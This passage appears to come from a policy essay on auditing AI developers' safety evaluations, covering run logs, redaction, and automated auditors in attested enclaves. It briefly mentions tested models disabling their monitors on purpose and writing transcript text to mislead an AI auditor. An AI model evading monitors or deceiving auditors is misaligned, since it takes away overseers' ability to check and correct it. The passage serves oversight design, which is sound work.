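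The auditor can then spend its time looking for runs outside the log. It can compare the entries with the company's records of GPU jobs and stored outputs, and ask staff whether they tested the model anywhere else. If an employee says there were forty runs and the developer won't confirm it, the log provides independent evidence, which Apollo Research needs under its agreement with OpenAI.

Redaction could still remove the result, so the developer and the auditor should agree beforehand that the number of runs and the number of bad runs are not confidential. If the developer insists on keeping the number of bad runs secret, readers still have the public count of runs and the auditor's statement that a redaction affected its conclusion.

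### Automated auditors in enclaves

Some records, such as the customer data that Anthropic withholds from METR, are too sensitive for even an embedded auditor to see. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse them instead. An enclave set up as in Attestable Audits could make this more trustworthy. The auditor's program would read the forty records and release only a short result, such as "40 runs, 3 with the monitor disabled". The attestation would show which program had read which files.

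It would not show that the developer had supplied all the files. The program should therefore check the records against the public log and give no result if any record is missing. The developer could also run the automated auditor several times with slightly different instructions and publish the mildest verdict, so the log has to include the audits too.

A simple program can count scores reliably, but deciding whether a model disabled the monitor on purpose takes judgement. The language model that Luo and colleagues used to check AI-written papers was wrong about a quarter of the time, even with the logs and code. That is good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but not for a final verdict. A transcript may also contain text that misleads the AI auditor, possibly written by the tested model. The human auditor should therefore be able to open every run that the program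 flags and a random sample of the rest.

Either kind of audit covers only the runs made before it ended. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a change to the model. If the auditor reports the number of log entries at the time of signing, readers can check later whether more runs have been logged since.
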